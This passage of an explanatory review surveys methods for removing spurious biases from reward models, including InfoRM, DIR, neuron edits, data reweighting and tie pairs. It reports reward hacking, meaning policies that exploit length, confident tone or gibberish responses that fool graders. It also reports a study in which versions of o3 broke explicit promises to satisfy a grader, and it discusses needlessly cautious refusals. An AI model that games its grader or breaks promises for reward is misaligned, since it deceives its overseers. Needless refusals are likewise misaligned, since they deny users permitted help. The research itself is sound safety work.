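Both arguments are sound but limited. DIR misses biases that nobody has named, and InfoRM selects features by how much they help prediction, which is only indirectly related to whether people care about them. A developer could use both penalties, with DIR for known biases and a bottleneck for weak or accidental ones, but a strong bias that nobody had named could still survive.

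### What the preference data would have to look like

For compression to work as intended, the features that people value must predict more of their choices per bit than the spurious ones. Data in which long answers are often bad would help, because they make length a weaker predictor without making quality a worse one. Random labelling errors instead make a fixed β compress more strongly, as in InfoRM's simulation, and this can eliminate a real feature that would have survived with cleaner labels.

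The spurious features must also add no information about annotators' choices beyond what the valued features provide. If annotators choose long answers only because those answers contain more detail, length is redundant once the model represents detail. But if annotators are in a hurry and sometimes reward length itself, length helps predict their choices even after the model has taken detail into account, so the bottleneck objective can favour keeping it.

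The simulation fits the favourable case unusually well. The gold model's score was used both to measure quality and to generate the labels, so nothing else in the text could add information about the labels, even after some were randomly reversed. Human labels may depend on features other than quality, so the simulation may overstate how reliably a bottleneck separates real from spurious features in human data.

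## Are the removed features the ones that policies exploit?

Policies probably do exploit some of the removed features. Policies trained with InfoRM write shorter answers and refuse fewer harmless requests than policies trained with a standard reward model, but neither result shows which features InfoRM removed from the representation. InfoRM and DIR mainly address exploits that rely on features common in the training pairs. They have little direct effect on features that are rare in those pairs but that a policy can still produce, and they cannot stop a policy from learning to pursue whatever its grader rewards.

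### Shorter answers and fewer refusals

Miao and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the bottleneck filters out spurious features. In 2024, they tracked average response length during training on a dozen sets of prompts, including general instructions, factual questions and safety prompts. Responses were much shorter with InfoRM than with a standard reward model. The researchers take this as a sign that InfoRM discards irrelevant information.

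The researchers also publish nine examples. In three, the policies trained with other reward models were needlessly cautious and InfoRM's policy was not. In another three, the other policies left out information that InfoRM's policy included, which suggests that its shorter answers did not lose detail. In the last three, the other policies repeated themselves. Because the researchers chose them, the examples don't show how common these differences are.

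Answers could become shorter even if InfoRM still encoded length. Repetition makes answers longer, so a reward model that stops rewarding repeated passages will lead to shorter answers even if it treats length as before. A policy that stays closer to the SFT model will also tend to produce answers of similar length to that model's. Or the representation may contain as much information about length as before, but the scoring network gives it less weight.

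The drop in needless refusals is even harder to explain by the removal of features. Policies should refuse dangerous requests, and InfoRM's policies beat those trained with a standard reward model alone on safety prompts, so its reward model presumably still distinguishes refusals from answers. It seems to take the prompt into account better when scoring a refusal, so a stock apology no longer gets a high score on every prompt.

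There is some theoretical reason to expect that information about length is actually removed. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research in which the longer response was preferred in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. At 63%, the threshold from the earlier calculation is (2 × 0.63 − 1)² ≈ 0.07, below the recommended β of 0.1. Considered alone, information about which response is longer should therefore disappear from the representation. But the calculation ignores the link between length and detail, which could keep some information about length in the representation as long as detail remains.

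### Probing and editing the representation

A probe, a small classifier trained to predict one feature from a vector, would test the claim more directly. It could be trained to predict which of two responses of similar quality is longer, using either the hidden states before InfoRM's bottleneck or the latent vectors after it. If it succeeded only with the hidden states, the bottleneck must have removed information about length, or at least made it undetectable to a classifier of that kind.

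The answer could depend on whether noise is added when the reward model scores a policy's responses. In the faint encoding described earlier, long and short responses have means of 0.3 and −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. A probe would tell long from short about 62% of the time using the noisy samples, but every time using the means. It is unclear whether InfoRM keeps the noise on during scoring, so researchers would need to test the probe on both the samples and the means.

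A probe can find information that the score may not use, so researchers also need to test whether that information affects the score. They can edit a single feature of a response, for instance by padding it with restatements, and measure how much the score changes. They can also remove the direction that the probe found from the vector and score the response again. The planted flattery phrase was an edit to the response, and it did not clearly change InfoRM's score. For length, Miao and colleagues instead analysed the output of trained policies.

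### What five reward models still respond to

Fein and colleagues applied both kinds of edit to five published reward models, four of them recent and one older. To find the direction for a feature, they averaged the final hidden states of responses with the feature, subtracted the average for responses without it, and scaled the result to length 1. Writing p for this direction and h for a hidden state, the edited state is

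h − α (p·h) p

With α = 1, the edit removes everything that h contains along p.

The test for length bias used school mathematics questions. Each reward model was given a wrong answer of about 184 words, a concise correct answer of 171 words and a verbose correct answer of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is concise or verbose. The older model chose the correct answer far more often when it was verbose, while several of the newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was verbose. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and had evidently overcorrected. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap between the concise and verbose results in both kinds of model.

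An overall correlation between score and length would not have revealed this overcorrection. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, one of the overcorrected models had a positive correlation of 0.267. So the modest fall in correlation that Li and colleagues report for DIR is little evidence of how padding affects the reward model's scores when correctness is fixed.

The linear edit also reduced two other biases. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and the edit reduced this effect in every model. The position of an answer in a list affected the scores, and the edit clearly reduced that effect in three of the five models.

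Sycophancy persisted when the researchers tried to remove it. They selected questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without making the models worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right. A preference for the writing style of particular language models also persisted. Its correlation with reward averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

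The sycophancy result suggests a limitation of both information penalties. Agreeing with a user is often correct, so agreement can help predict preferences, and a bottleneck may therefore keep it. For the same reason, a DIR penalty on agreement could remove useful information along with the sycophancy.

Fein and colleagues used the edited reward models to choose the best of 64 answers, but did not train a policy. Removing the length direction improved the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval for four of the five models and raised average accuracy on mathematics questions from 62.1% to 62.8%.

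### Editing neurons and reweighting pairs

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, made a finer edit. They looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the words of the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Whenever the reward model scored a response, they set the activity of each of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to its median, so the neurons could no longer reflect differences between responses.

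The effect on the reward models was small. On pairs where the better response had less of the feature, accuracy rose by 0.1 points for length and by 0.4 to 0.8 points for word overlap. For exclamation marks, it rose by 1 point in one reward model and not at all in the other. It did not change for bold text and fell by about a point for paragraphs.

These researchers trained policies with DPO on data labelled by the edited reward models. The length-corrected win rate of a Llama 3 8B policy rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with one reward model and from 37.8% to 39.5% with the other. The policies' answers stayed within 1% of their previous length, so the improvement must have come from something other than a change in length. Apparently, neurons other than those that track length also lead a reward model to favour long answers.

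Wang and colleagues changed the training data instead. They made many small random changes to a trained reward model's weights and recorded the loss on each training pair and on parts of RM-Bench. If the loss on a pair and the loss on part of the benchmark tend to rise and fall together, giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on that part. They call this quantity a susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov( benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss )

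A negative value means more weight on the pair would lower the benchmark loss. The researchers solved for weights that should raise accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, and lower accuracy on the easy pairs. They retrained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B with those weights. One version set one target for each difficulty level, and another set separate targets for five kinds of prompt.

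The table compares the RM-Bench accuracy of this method, the neuron edits, and two older corrections that Shinoda and colleagues tested on FsfairX, the larger of their reward models. One correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character. The other, a calibration by Huang and colleagues, estimates how much of the score comes from length and subtracts that.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
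|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Neuron edits | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| FsfairX | Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX | Length calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighting, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighting, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% |

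Reweighting weakened the preference for long and formatted answers, but accuracy on the normal pairs, where the two styles match, changed by less than two points under every correction. As with DIR, most of the gain on the hard pairs comes from a weaker preference for elaborate answers, not from better judgement of content. The length calibration reversed the preference, so FsfairX became much more accurate when the wrong answer was the elaborate one.

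Reweighting with three targets also made accuracy collapse on safety prompts that ought to be answered. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs and addressed it by setting separate targets for such prompts. Refusals tend to be short and plain, which may be why a correction against elaborate answers favoured them. On RewardBench 2, which was not used to set the targets, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and by 4.3 points with fifteen. These results measure the accuracy of reward models, so they do not show what a policy would learn.

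### When the feature is partly legitimate

Overcorrection is hard to avoid when a feature is partly a sign of something that people want. Suppose the length of an answer is the sum of its detail, D, and its padding, P. The two vary independently and by the same amount, and people value only detail. A perfect reward model would score D alone, and its score would have a correlation of 0.71 with length. Subtracting the part of the score that length predicts gives

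D − ½(D + P) = ½D − ½P

The corrected score is uncorrelated with length, but it penalises padding as strongly as it rewards detail, and its correlation with what people value drops from 1 to 0.71. In this example, removing the correlation with length would make a reward model worse.

Fein and colleagues found the same problem in real reward models when they tested confidence. They added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, and checked whether reward models preferred high confidence on the questions the models could answer themselves. In one model, completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged. The first model mostly had a bias towards confident language, while the second had learned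 something useful about when confidence is justified.

InfoRM and DIR each control the strength of their penalty with a single weight, and neither can separate the legitimate part of a feature from the rest unless the preference data distinguish the two.

### Adding pairs without a winner

Changing the data can provide that separation. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a model relies on a spurious feature because the feature differs on average between winners and losers, or because it correlates with a real feature that does.

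Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the spurious feature. Each response counts as the winner half the time. If m is the gap between the two scores, the average loss on a tie is

−½ ( ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m) )

The loss on a tie is smallest, at 0.69, when the gap between the two responses' scores is zero. A gap of 2 raises it to 1.13, so training pushes the two scores together. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, so the researchers select the ties with the largest gaps.

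One test used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter language model to recommend hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined most of a hotel's value, and seven irrelevant properties correlated with it. The researchers then reversed those correlations. With 500 selected ties, the model was right 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a similar test with emojis planted in safe and unsafe answers, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

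Both biases were therefore at least partly removed, but the researchers had planted them and knew exactly how to change them without changing anything else. Padding an answer with empty sentences might similarly change only its length, but making a natural answer less flattering while keeping its value the same is much harder. Although this experiment trained a policy, it measured accuracy on given comparisons, not what the policy would write under prolonged reinforcement learning.

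### When optimisation moves to another feature

Even a successful correction can lead a policy to exploit something else. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy. They trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO, and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each.

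As the length penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA and did not change on multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Dropping expressions of doubt increases reward both by shortening the answer and by making it sound more confident, which reward models tend to favour.

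The choice of reward model may have made the result worse. It was one of the recent models that Fein and colleagues had found to penalise verbose correct answers, so the length penalty was added to a model that already overcorrected for length. A penalty on every token also directly rewards brevity, whereas DIR is meant to make the reward independent of length. Policies trained with DIR improved on TriviaQA.

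Still, the result shows that InfoRM's shorter answers could mean either that the policy stopped exploiting length or that it started exploiting confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also found a link between length and flattery. In 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But sycophancy did not change significantly in their own training runs.

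Benchmarks for reward models cannot detect this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward model can produce four different outcomes, depending only on the starting policy. One policy improves, another improves but picks up a new bias, a third exchanges one bias for another without improving, and the fourth gets worse because of overcorrection. Every measurement on a fixed set of responses is identical in the four cases, even if it includes the true reward. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to train a policy or select responses with the corrected reward model and measure several features of the outputs. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough to do this.

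They also tested Huang and colleagues' length calibration in best-of-n selection. Across all prompts together, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons on AlpacaEval, all four recent reward models favoured shorter answers after calibration. For three of them, the within-prompt correlation was larger in absolute value than before calibration.

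### Features that are rare in the training pairs

The biases discussed so far occur often enough in preference data for a penalty to act on them. DIR neutralised a formatting bias that came from false labels on about 2% of the pairs. But a property that occurs in only one pair in 100,000 carries at most about 0.0002 bits per pair on average. Removing it barely lowers the loss, and a single pass over the data gives training few chances to remove it. A property that never occurs in the data has no effect on either penalty.

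A policy can still produce responses with such properties. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), adversarial responses with a repetitive structure had an average reward above 30, compared with 17.5 for reference answers by GPT-5. Training on ordinary comparisons doesn't teach a reward model how to score such text, so the score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

A bottleneck might help indirectly, because it leaves unfamiliar text fewer active dimensions through which to affect the score. The stock refusals that InfoRM reduced may be an example, since preference data are unlikely to contain the same apology in reply to many unrelated questions. IBL, which penalises latent distance from the SFT model's responses, addresses rare features more directly, but only if the encoder places text with those features far from those responses. DIR cannot address such features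 unless developers add labelled examples to the training pairs.

### Policies that aim at the grader

A policy might also learn to model its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and produce whatever it predicts the grader will reward. This behaviour would not depend on any particular spurious feature. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

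They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that cares about what its developers want should follow the leadership's supposed preference, while one that tries to satisfy the grader should follow the grader's.

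A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, though unevenly across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents described conflicts between users and developers, with no grader involved, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not to everything it read in the documents.

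Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average before this training and by 86 points afterwards.

The graders in this run were not reward models like those in the InfoRM and DIR experiments, so the results may not carry over directly. But the same difficulty would arise, because both information penalties change which properties of a response affect its score, and a policy that aims to satisfy the grader would adapt to the new score. If the reward model were perfect, this policy would behave well throughout training and receive the same rewards as one that aims to help the user, so reinforcement learning would not favour either. However, a better reward model leaves fewer cases in which satisfying the grader conflicts with helping the user, so the policy gets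 less practice in putting the grader first.
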